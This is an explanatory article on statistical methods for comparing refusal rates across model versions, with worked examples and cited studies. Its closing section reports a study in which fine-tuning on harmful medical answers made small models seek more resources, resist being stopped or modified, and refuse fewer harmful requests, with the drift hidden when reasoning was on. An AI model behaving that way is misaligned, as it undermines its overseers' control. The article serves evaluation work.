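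The judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge with unlimited replies to label gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 91% at a true refusal rate of 15%, and about 99% at a rate of 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies met this condition.

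### Two judges and a human reader

Reporting results under two judges requires no human labels, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal in several versions of Google's Gemma with a phrase rule and a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3. For the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, the phrase rule gave a rate of 0.4% and the classifier gave 3.2%. For the fine-tuned versions, the phrase rule usually gave the higher rate, so the apparent effect of fine-tuning depends on the judge. If both judges had missed the same soft refusals, their agreement would have been misleading.

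Human labels are also somewhat uncertain. The two annotators for *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed on 90.5% of replies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled replies to the *XSTest* prompts and disagreed mostly about replies that partially complied. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, and notes that if the model fails, the labelling instructions may need revision.

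In a paired comparison, a human reviewer can start by reading the discordant pairs, since these determine McNemar's test. In the false-drop example with 400 prompts, if both versions refused the same prompts, the judge would report about 16 discordant pairs, and the reviewer would find that both versions had refused in all of them. This check misses prompts where the judge's error hid a real difference, so the reviewer also needs to read a random sample of the pairs that the judge labelled alike. The reviewer should not know which version produced which reply.

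## Did the gap between subgroups change, and how many tests were run to find it?

An evaluator who trusts the labels can run McNemar's test on each topic separately. On the medical prompts, the old version alone refused 16 and the new version alone refused 4, so χ² = 12²/20 = 7.2 and p = 0.007. On the security prompts, the counts are 14 and 10, so χ² = 4²/24 = 0.67 and p = 0.41. Neither test compares the topics, so these results don't establish that the update helped with medical questions but not with security ones, or that the gap between the topics widened.

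### The difference between two changes

To compare the topics, the evaluator takes the same per-prompt differences as in the paired t-test (old label minus new label). Their mean is 0.06 for medical prompts and 0.02 for security prompts. With b and c again for the two kinds of discordant pair, and n for the number of prompts in the topic, their variance is

(b + c)/n − (mean change)²,

which is 0.0964 for medical prompts and 0.1196 for security prompts. Dividing by n − 1 = 199 and taking the square root gives standard errors of 2.20 and 2.45 points. The topics have different prompts, so their variances add:

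z = (6 − 2) / √(2.20² + 2.45²) = 4/3.29 = 1.21.

Welch's t-test, applied this time to changes instead of labels, gives a p-value of 0.22 and a 95% interval of −2.5 to 10.5 points for the change in the gap. The data are compatible with an update that helped both topics equally.

Gelman and Stern described this mistake in a 2006 article, after Gelman's 2005 blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. The post compares an estimated effect of 25 with one of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second isn't, but their difference is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which isn't significant. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. The mistake was possible in 157 of them and appeared in 79. In about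 a third of those 79, the missing test would probably have supported the claim anyway.

Even when two subgroups have nearly identical effects, one can be statistically significant and the other not. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, invent a drug trial in which the risk ratio for death is 0.73 among 500 older patients and 0.71 among 260 younger ones. Only the result for older patients is significant, because the younger group is smaller. A test of the difference between the two risk ratios gives p = 0.89.

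In a regression, the difference between the changes is the *interaction* term, β₃:

refusal rate = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × security + β₃ × new × security.

In percentage points, β₀ is 15 (the old version's medical rate), β₁ is −6, β₂ is 5 and β₃ is 4. Testing whether β₃ is zero, with standard errors clustered by prompt, is almost exactly the z-test above. With more than two topics, the evaluator can first test whether the changes differ at all. The statistic is

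Q = Σ (change in topic − average change)² / (standard error of that change)²,

where the average gives more weight to topics with smaller standard errors. With k topics and no true differences, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two topics, it equals z².

A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that the update affected both topics equally. The interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall fall (3.29 points against 1.65), and *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can give a false sense of consistency. Godolphin and colleagues note that researchers sometimes raise the significance threshold for interactions from 5% to 10%, a change they should agree on in advance. When there is no evidence of a difference, Godolphin and colleagues advise relying on the overall estimate, which in the running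 example is a fall of about four points for both topics.

### Points, ratios or odds?

Whether two changes are equal depends on how one measures them, and the running example gives different p-values on each scale.

| Measure (new against old) | Medical | Security | New security rate if the changes were equal | p for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −6 points | −2 points | 14.0% | 0.22 |
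| Risk ratio | 0.60 | 0.90 | 12.0% | 0.08 |
| Odds ratio | 0.56 | 0.88 | 12.3% | 0.09 |

Each row tests a different null hypothesis. The fourth column shows what the security rate would have been if it had changed as much as the medical rate on that scale. The observed 18% is further from 12% than from 14%, so the evidence of a difference is stronger on the ratio scales. (The odds ratios here compare overall rates. The mixed model's odds ratios for the same prompt, 0.25 and 0.71, give p = 0.13.) An evaluator who had adopted the 10% threshold could therefore report a significant interaction or none, depending on the scale.

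The disagreement can be much larger when subgroups start from very different rates. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems. Ultrasound reduced the treatment rate from 97% to 68% where doctors had a strong suspicion, and from 32% to 28% where they had a moderate one. The interaction test gives p = 0.14 for risk ratios but p < 0.001 for odds ratios and risk differences. The article advises investigators to choose, before the analysis, the measure on which they expect the subgroups to be most alike.

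For refusals, the choice of scale depends on what the update was supposed to do. If it removes a fixed share of the old version's mistakes, such as refusals triggered by one alarming word that is equally common among refused prompts in every topic, a common risk ratio is plausible. If it makes the model slightly less cautious about everything, a common odds ratio may fit better. The difference in percentage points matters most to users, because it is how many fewer requests per hundred the model refuses. But if refusals fall in one topic and rise in the other, the two effects differ on every scale.

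### Twenty tests, one false alarm

Evaluators rarely test only two topics. Suppose an update changes nothing and an evaluator tests 20 topics independently at the 5% level. The chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

Corrections for multiple testing make the significance threshold stricter. With a threshold of 0.05 and m tests, the *Bonferroni correction* compares every p-value with 0.05/m. *Holm's procedure* sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on up to 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both control the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests, however the tests depend on each other. Holm's procedure detects every difference that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni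 is its simplicity.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The table applies all three to the fall in refusals on six topics, four of which are invented for this example.

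| Topic | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.007 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Chemistry | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Law | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Finance | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| History | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Security | 0.41 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, four topics are significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three, Holm keeps two and Bonferroni keeps only medicine. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps more because it allows some false findings. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) notes that subgroup p-values can become dependent when they rely on one model fitted to all the data.

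Significant effects within subgroups aren't evidence that the effect differs between them, even after correction for multiple testing. *ATHOS* (2026) presents a test for overlapping subgroups and uses it to compare two HIV treatments. The test confirms a benefit in 73 subgroups, while Holm's procedure confirms one in 62. But none of the eleven patient characteristics had a difference in benefit between its levels that was statistically significant after Holm's correction.

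### What counts as one family of tests?

The result of a multiple-testing correction depends on which tests the evaluator counts together. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 harmless *OR-Bench* prompts, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". They ran a one-sided exact McNemar test for each of 20 combinations of model, language and opening, and 15 increases remained significant after Holm's correction. When the user claimed to work for a national supreme court, the refusal rate of Apertus, a Swiss model, rose from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, an increase that would remain significant under any reasonable correction (Holm-corrected p = 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵).

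The result for Qwen 3 with the lawyer opening is less secure. Its refusals rose from 2.2% to 3.8%. The appendix marks this increase as significant (corrected p = 0.045), but the main text describes Qwen's increases as not significant. The number of tests corrected together may explain the conflict. In German, Qwen refused no prompts without the supreme-court opening and three with it, so the uncorrected p-value is 0.125. Holm's procedure over all 20 tests would at least triple that, but the printed value is 0.25. The printed values would fit if the 12 English tests were corrected separately from the 8 French and German ones. In that case, Qwen's uncorrected p-value with the lawyer opening is about 0.011, and correcting over all 20 tests gives about 0.07.

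Their one-sided tests also can't detect a fall in refusals. An opening that told Gemma 4 to ignore its usual content restrictions lowered its refusal rate from 10.7% to 9.3%, and the test gives p = 0.94. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.18, which isn't significant either, but the one-sided test would have missed even a large fall.

Kucherenko and colleagues also conclude that the supreme-court opening affects Apertus much less in German, where refusals rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. They report a test of the increase within each language, but no test of the difference between the two increases. The published rates are enough to test it. The increases differ by 22 points, which is more than ten standard errors even if the prompts overlap in the least favourable way.

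Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, ran many more tests but found much less. They told four models to answer as a woman, a Hispanic person, a refugee and so on, and compared accuracy between personas on 100 questions in each of 18 subjects. Comparing ten pairs of personas in every subject and model took 720 McNemar tests. Only five differences were significant, and two survived a Bonferroni correction.

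Sorokovikova and colleagues corrected only for the number of pairs within each group of personas, which is one for sex, three for type of migrant and six for ethnicity. They therefore made no correction to the comparison of men with women, although they repeated it 72 times. Correcting for all 720 tests would require a p-value below 0.00007. With the exact test, at least 15 of the 100 answers would have to change, even if all the changes were in the same direction.

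Five significant results are also far fewer than the 36 we would expect from 720 tests, each with a 5% error rate. Many comparisons probably had too few discordant pairs to reach significance. The results therefore show no pattern of bias in accuracy, but the tests couldn't have detected a small one.

In a second experiment, models judged whether a user's answer was correct. Sorokovikova and colleagues applied no correction because they compared only men with women, although they repeated that comparison for several models and for both right and wrong answers. More of these differences were significant, and in every significant case the model accepted women's answers more often. Many significant results in the same direction are unlikely to arise by chance, and a Bonferroni correction does not account for that pattern.

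Even if an evaluator runs only one test, the true false-positive rate is above the nominal 5% if they would have run a different test on different data. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* describes how one theory can explain a significant result among men only or among women only. Similarly, an evaluator who sees medical refusals fall can say that the developer worked on health questions. If security refusals had fallen instead, the evaluator could just as easily have said that the developer was responding to complaints from engineers.

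### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Corrections reduce false positives but make real differences harder to detect. This can be a bad trade-off in safety testing, because a missed failure could put a more dangerous model into public use, while a false alarm might take a day of rereading replies. Suppose a new version answers eight dangerous chemistry requests that the old version refused, and refuses none that the old version answered. The exact p-value is 0.008. If chemistry is one of 20 topics, Bonferroni and Holm require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0025, so the evaluator would report no significant change.

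Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, object to corrections more generally. They challenge the focus on Type I errors and recommend multilevel models. In their 2008 draft, they explain that classical corrections widen each estimate's interval but leave the estimate unchanged, while partial pooling moves the estimates. Partial pooling would not help here because it would pull the chemistry result towards the average of 19 topics in which nothing had changed.

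Evaluators can avoid much of the multiple-testing problem by deciding in advance which subgroups matter. If chemistry is the only primary hypothesis, its p-value of 0.008 needs no correction. An evaluator can also divide the 5% significance level unequally, such as by testing chemistry at 4% and sharing the remaining 1% among the other 19 topics. The chance of any false positive is still at most 5%, and chemistry's p-value is well below its 0.04 threshold. *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots* (2026) considers planned subgroup analyses generally more reliable than exploratory ones if they have enough data and a strategy for multiple tests. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* asks researchers to describe which analyses they planned and which arose from the data, so that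 readers can tell the two apart.

Evaluators can't plan tests for failures that nobody expected, but they can search many topics with a lenient threshold, treat every hit as a suspicion, and test it on fresh prompts. Medical researchers can't do this as easily, because new patients are much harder to get than new prompts. If three topics look worse in the search, the second round needs a correction for only three tests. Until that round is finished, the developer can treat a suspicion as a reason to delay a release without claiming to have proved anything.

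### The same rates, a different mix

An overall refusal rate can change even if the rate in every subgroup stays the same. The new version refuses 9% of medical prompts and 18% of security prompts, which gives 13.5% when the topics are equally common. If the next test set is one-quarter medical and three-quarters security, the same model will refuse 15.75%. With 4,000 prompts in each set, the two-proportion z-test gives p = 0.004. The test correctly detects a difference in the overall rates, but that difference comes entirely from the change in topic mix.

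Real refusal rates vary enough between topics for this to matter. In the data of Kucherenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused 35% of the French prompts about illegal acts and between 9% and 15% in each of the other four categories when the prompts had no legal opening. Each category has 200 prompts, so the average is 16.8%. If half the prompts had been about illegal acts and the rest had been divided equally among the other categories, the average would have been 23.6%.

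The overall refusal rate can rise even when every subgroup's rate falls, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose an update lowers the refusal rate from 15% to 9% on medical requests and from 20% to 18% on all others, while the share of requests that are medical drops from 90% to 10%. The old overall rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 20% = 15.5%, and the new one is 0.1 × 9% + 0.9 × 18% = 17.1%. A developer who monitored only the overall rate would conclude that the update had made over-refusal worse.

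The evaluator can separate the two effects. With w for a topic's share of the prompts, p for its refusal rate, Δ for a change between versions and a bar for the average of the two versions,

change in overall rate = Σ w̄ × Δp + Σ p̄ × Δw.

In the example, the first sum, the change due to the model, is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × (−2) = −4 points. The second, the change due to the mix, is 12 × (−0.8) + 19 × 0.8 = +5.6 points. Together they give the observed rise of 1.6 points. It is simpler to fix the weights in advance and apply them to both versions' rates. Giving both versions the same prompts also fixes the weights, so the problem arises mainly when developers compare live traffic from different months or revise a test set between releases. Fixed weights can't correct for a changing mix *within* a topic, for example if users start to ask harder security questions.

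The mix can also distort the gap between subgroups when an evaluator pools several benchmarks. Suppose a model refuses 5% of the prompts in one benchmark and 25% in another, regardless of topic. If 180 of the 200 medical prompts come from the first benchmark and 180 of the 200 security prompts come from the second, the pooled rates are 7% and 23%, although the gap within each benchmark is zero. *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (2025) reports a real medical case in which the average difference within studies was about twice the difference between the pooled averages. Evaluators can avoid mistaking differences between benchmarks for differences between topics by calculating the gap within each benchmark and then averaging the gaps.

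## How many prompts are needed, and when can one say that nothing changed?

Before comparing two versions, an evaluator has to choose the number of prompts based on the smallest change worth detecting, how often the versions disagree, and the acceptable risk of missing that change. The same calculation gives the size of the change that a non-significant result could have missed.

### The sample-size formula

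With a 5% threshold, a test declares a difference when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed one varies around δ. In 80% of studies it lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, that point must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, so δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the difference for a single prompt. Solving for n gives the formula in Miller:

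n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² = 7.85 × V/δ².

When both versions answer the same prompts, V is close to the share of discordant pairs, which is 44/400 = 0.11 in the running example. The exact variance subtracts δ², which makes little difference here. When each version answers a different set of prompts, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.144 + 0.117 = 0.261, and n is the number of prompts per version.

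| Difference to detect with 80% power | V | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4-point change, shared prompts | 0.110 | 540 |
| 4-point change, separate prompts | 0.261 | 1,280 per version |
| 2-point change, shared prompts | 0.110 | 2,160 |
| 5-point gap between topics (15% against 20%) | 0.288 | 900 per topic |
| 4-point difference between the changes in two topics | 0.216 | 1,060 per topic |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of prompts needed. The last two rows show that 200 prompts per topic were far too few for some of our questions about the running example. If the old version's true refusal rates for the two topics were 15% and 20%, a test of that size would detect the gap only about 26% of the time. If the true changes for the two topics differed by four points, it would detect that difference about 23% of the time.

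Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about a third more prompts, 720 instead of 540. Detecting small differences between low refusal rates requires far more. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 have reported refusal rates of 0.13% and 0.23% on benign prompts, for which the formula gives about 28,000 separate prompts per model.

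The savings from pairing are usually large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula assumes a paired analysis.) Multiplying an unpaired sample size by one minus the correlation gives nearly the right paired number, here 1,280 × 0.41 ≈ 530. Kotawala warns that this shortcut gives half the correct answer if the unpaired sample size was calculated from only one model's variance. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, that mistake gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

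### Guessing how often the versions will disagree

The evaluator has to guess V before collecting the data, and a guess that is too low can leave the evaluation with too few prompts. If 20% of the pairs were discordant instead of 11%, detecting a four-point change would take 980 shared prompts. Miller's worked example gives 969 questions for a three-point difference, so he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. His own assumptions actually give about 727, because the variance error mentioned earlier carries over. The example also assumes a particular V, so 1,000 is not a safe minimum for every comparison.

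Two comparisons on the same questions can also differ in precision. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question-answering systems, a 3.0-point gain between systems that seldom disagreed was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that disagreed more often.

Results from earlier versions are a good source for the guess at the share of discordant pairs, and the evaluator can revise it partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes clinical trials that re-estimate this share without revealing which treatment is doing better. For refusals, a colleague could count the prompts on which the versions disagree and report only that total. Checking the p-value instead and stopping as soon as it falls below 5% would raise the Type I error rate.

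If the number of prompts is fixed, the formula gives the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that the study would detect with the stated power:

δ = 2.80 × √(V/n).

For 400 shared prompts with 11% discordant pairs, this is 4.6 points. The four-point fall in the running example was still significant, because an observed difference only needs to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 points. A true fall of four points would be significant in about two out of three such studies.

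Small studies can detect only large differences. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, planned a test of whether models refuse ordinary requests about some Iraqi communities more often than others. With 50 matched pairs, of which they assume 15 will be discordant, the exact McNemar test has 80% power only if the discordant pairs split about 84% to 16%, a gap of about 20 percentage points in refusal rates. They calculated this before running any model and commit to reporting the smallest detectable effect with every finding of no difference.

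### More replies, more prompts or more sources?

Miller's full formula for V again separates data noise (ω²) from prediction noise, which extra replies reduce:

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B.

Here ω² measures how much the true change in the chance of refusal varies from prompt to prompt. Each σ² is the average variance of a single reply from one version, and K is the number of replies per prompt. The table applies the formula to the running example with two values of the within-prompt correlation.

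| Replies per prompt from each version | Minimum detectable difference, correlation 0.6 | Minimum detectable difference, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 4.0 |

At a correlation of 0.6, most of the 44 disagreements are prediction noise, which repeated sampling averages out. At 0.9, each version nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, so more replies per prompt add little information. Using 2,000 prompts with one reply each would lower the minimum detectable difference to 2.1 points in both cases, with the same total number of replies as the third row.

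More prompts help much less if they come from the same few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on a mathematics benchmark that makes many versions of each problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from between 10 and 100 templates and recorded how much one small model's score varied between draws.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Usual 95% interval contains the true score | Interval from resampling whole templates contains it |
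|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The within-template correlation was 0.74, so another problem from the same template added very little information. With 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. In a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the within-project correlation was only about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

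These are scores of single models. When two versions are compared, some of the shared variation cancels, so the relevant correlation is between the *changes* on prompts from the same source. If it is 0.3, an evaluator who writes five paraphrases of each question would need about 240 questions, or 1,190 prompts, to match 540 unrelated prompts. With fewer than about 160 questions, no number of paraphrases would be enough. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations, although it varies between models in his own results.

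### What a non-significant result leaves open

On the 200 security prompts, the refusal rate fell from 20% to 18% (p = 0.41). The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 2.8. If the true fall were two points, a test on this many prompts would miss it about 87% of the time, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence against a fall of that size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant p-value is consistent with both equivalence and insufficient power.

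Even perfect agreement doesn't rule out a difference. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on all 141 prompts from Weidener and colleagues, but by the rule of three they could still disagree on up to about 2% of similar prompts.

To claim that nothing important changed, the evaluator first chooses a *margin*, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall as large. The evaluator declares equivalence only if both are significant, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin on both sides. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test uses one end of it, with 5% beyond that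 end.

The overall fall in the running example is 4.0 points with a standard error of 1.65, so the 90% interval is 4.0 ± 1.645 × 1.65, or 1.3 to 6.7 points, which extends beyond the 5-point margin. The test against a fall of 5 points gives z = (5 − 4)/1.65 = 0.61 and a one-sided p-value of 0.27, so the data don't rule out a fall that large.

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur. The second and fourth rows below are hypothetical.

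| Shared prompts | Fall (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, both topics | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.2 | 1.3 to 6.7 | Yes | No |
| 4,000, same rates | 4.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 3.1 to 4.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 200, security only | 2.0 | −2.8 to 6.8 | −2.0 to 6.0 | No | No |
| 2,000, 11% discordant | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No | Yes |

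Gringras (2026) reports a real case like the second row in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He tested six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusal, both directly and inside "scaffolds", software that makes a model work in steps or review its own answers. He set a margin of 2 points before collecting the data. One scaffold that let the model use simple tools lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points on average. This drop was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but equivalent to no change within the margin. Because the average covers different models and benchmarks, it can't show that the scaffold is harmless for any particular one. Under another scaffold, one model's score on the flattery benchmark fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8.

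Demonstrating equivalence takes large samples. If the true difference is zero and 11% of pairs are discordant, reaching 80% power takes about 380 shared prompts for a margin of 5 percentage points, 2,360 for 2 points and 9,420 for 1 point.

### Which mistake should a safety evaluator fear?

Often only one direction matters. A *non-inferiority test* checks only whether the new version could be worse than the old one by the margin or more. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, so the unfavourable end of the 95% interval must be inside the margin. In the running example, "worse" means more refusals of harmless prompts. The whole 95% interval lies on the side of fewer refusals, so the new version passes with any margin, although it failed the equivalence test.

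On harmful prompts, the evaluator's concern is that the refusal rate has fallen. Suppose the old version refuses 388 of 400 harmful prompts and the new one refuses 384, with 10 refused only by the old version and 6 only by the new. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.45, so a developer could report no significant decline. But the 95% confidence interval for the change extends to a fall of about 3 percentage points, so the results do not establish non-inferiority with a margin of 2 points.

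Under "no significant decline", a new version passes unless the evaluator can show harm, so testing fewer prompts makes a bad version more likely to pass. Under non-inferiority, the developer has to rule out harm, which is harder with fewer prompts. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the new model's true decline is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. With one-sided 5% tests, the model passes 55.8% of the time under "no significant decline" and 0.083% of the time under non-inferiority.

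Correcting for multiple tests makes the first rule even more permissive, because detecting harm in any one subgroup then requires stronger evidence. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 subgroups, the probability of missing the harm in this example rises from 56% to about 90%.

A non-inferiority test with too few prompts will often fail a safe version. In the example with harmful prompts, where about 4% of pairs are discordant, a new version exactly as safe as the old one would pass only about half the time with 400 prompts and a margin of 2 points. Raising that to 80% takes 785 prompts, or about 3,140 if the new version's true refusal rate is one point lower. For a dangerous capability, a safety evaluator should usually require the test anyway, since delaying a safe version is easier to reverse than releasing an unsafe one. Requiring the same proof for every minor topic would block nearly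 every update.

Even researchers who use a margin sometimes mistakenly compare it with the observed change instead of the lower end of the confidence interval. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a cheaper controller could take over some of the steps in a language model's tasks. Its preregistered rule required the observed change in success to be no worse than −2 points, and all three model families met it. For one of them, Kimi, the 95% interval went down to −5 points, so a loss of more than 2 points was still plausible.

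The choice of margin can decide whether a test finds equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 points, chosen to match the width of its difficulty bands. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed, although McNemar's test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. At least one would have failed with a margin of 4 points. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia that used a margin of 8 points.

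A margin also has to suit the starting rate. With a margin of two percentage points, a model that refuses 0.1% of harmless requests could refuse 20 times as many and stay within it. On harmful requests, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97% triples the number that the model answers. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a wide margin, so it is better for a published policy or an outside evaluator to set the margin before anyone sees the results.

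If no margin has been agreed, the evaluator can report the narrowest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for its own measure. In the running example, that margin is 6.7 points. Readers can then decide whether a change of that size would matter to them.

### A drift that reasoning concealed

Kaplan used most of these methods to study whether *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrow set of examples, changes how a model behaves elsewhere. He trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Only Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers. He compared each trained model with a version trained only on correct medical advice, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself.

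He tested the models on three sets of questions:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model declines more resources or influence than its task needs (30 questions, six paraphrases each).
- **Oversight:** whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, six paraphrases each).
- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses them (35 questions from the public benchmark HarmBench, without paraphrases).

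Each model answered every prompt twice. Kaplan paired the answers by prompt and computed the intervals with a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole questions. The design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 in the self-interest comparisons for which he reports one.

His *null test* compared the two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests. We would expect about 6 errors in these 120 checks and there were 3, so the intervals were not too narrow for this kind of noise.

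The minimum detectable change was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest, 5 to 11 for oversight and 11 to 23 for refusal of harmful requests. The self-interest test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, because the model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little. The refusal test was the least precise because it had only 35 questions. At the same level of noise, it would need about 170 to 760 questions to detect a five-point change.

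The table shows the change in the share of desired answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of the training set. When they made up 75%, the 90% interval for the change was −2.9 to 0.9 points, so the result was equivalent to no change within 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same trained model had shifted by 30 points. The equivalence result therefore held only with reasoning on, and a developer who relied on it would be wrong about users who turn reasoning off to save time or money.

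Results for harmful requests were similar. At a share of 75%, the average rating from a second judge, which scored replies from 1 to 7, did not change with reasoning on but fell by 1.43 points with it off. At the same share, 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) reduced the self-interest shift from about 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training, or that training on answers without reasoning mainly changes direct answers, but his data don't distinguish between these explanations.

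Several other results did not rule out large changes. For Llama trained on correct advice, the self-interest shift was only −2.2 points, but the smallest equivalence margin it would have met was 8.6 points. After training on correct advice, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79% with reasoning on, a drop that could have been noise. With reasoning off, they fell by 31 points. Kaplan did not plan this comparison in advance, but it is a good reason not to read the reasoning-on result as "no change".

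Kaplan reports bounds instead of testing a fixed margin, and says that he did not choose his 5-point reference value before the measurements. The bound of 2.9 points also leaves out error from differences between servers. He ran some of the models on different servers, and readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between them. A null test reveals such variation only if its two sets of answers come from different servers.

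The study covers two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan induced the drift deliberately with training data known to be harmful. An ordinary update could cause smaller or different changes. Most training conditions had only one run. Kaplan designed the self-interest and oversight questions and decided which answers counted as desirable, so someone else's questions might show different shifts. Larger models may not conceal drift in the same way when they reason.
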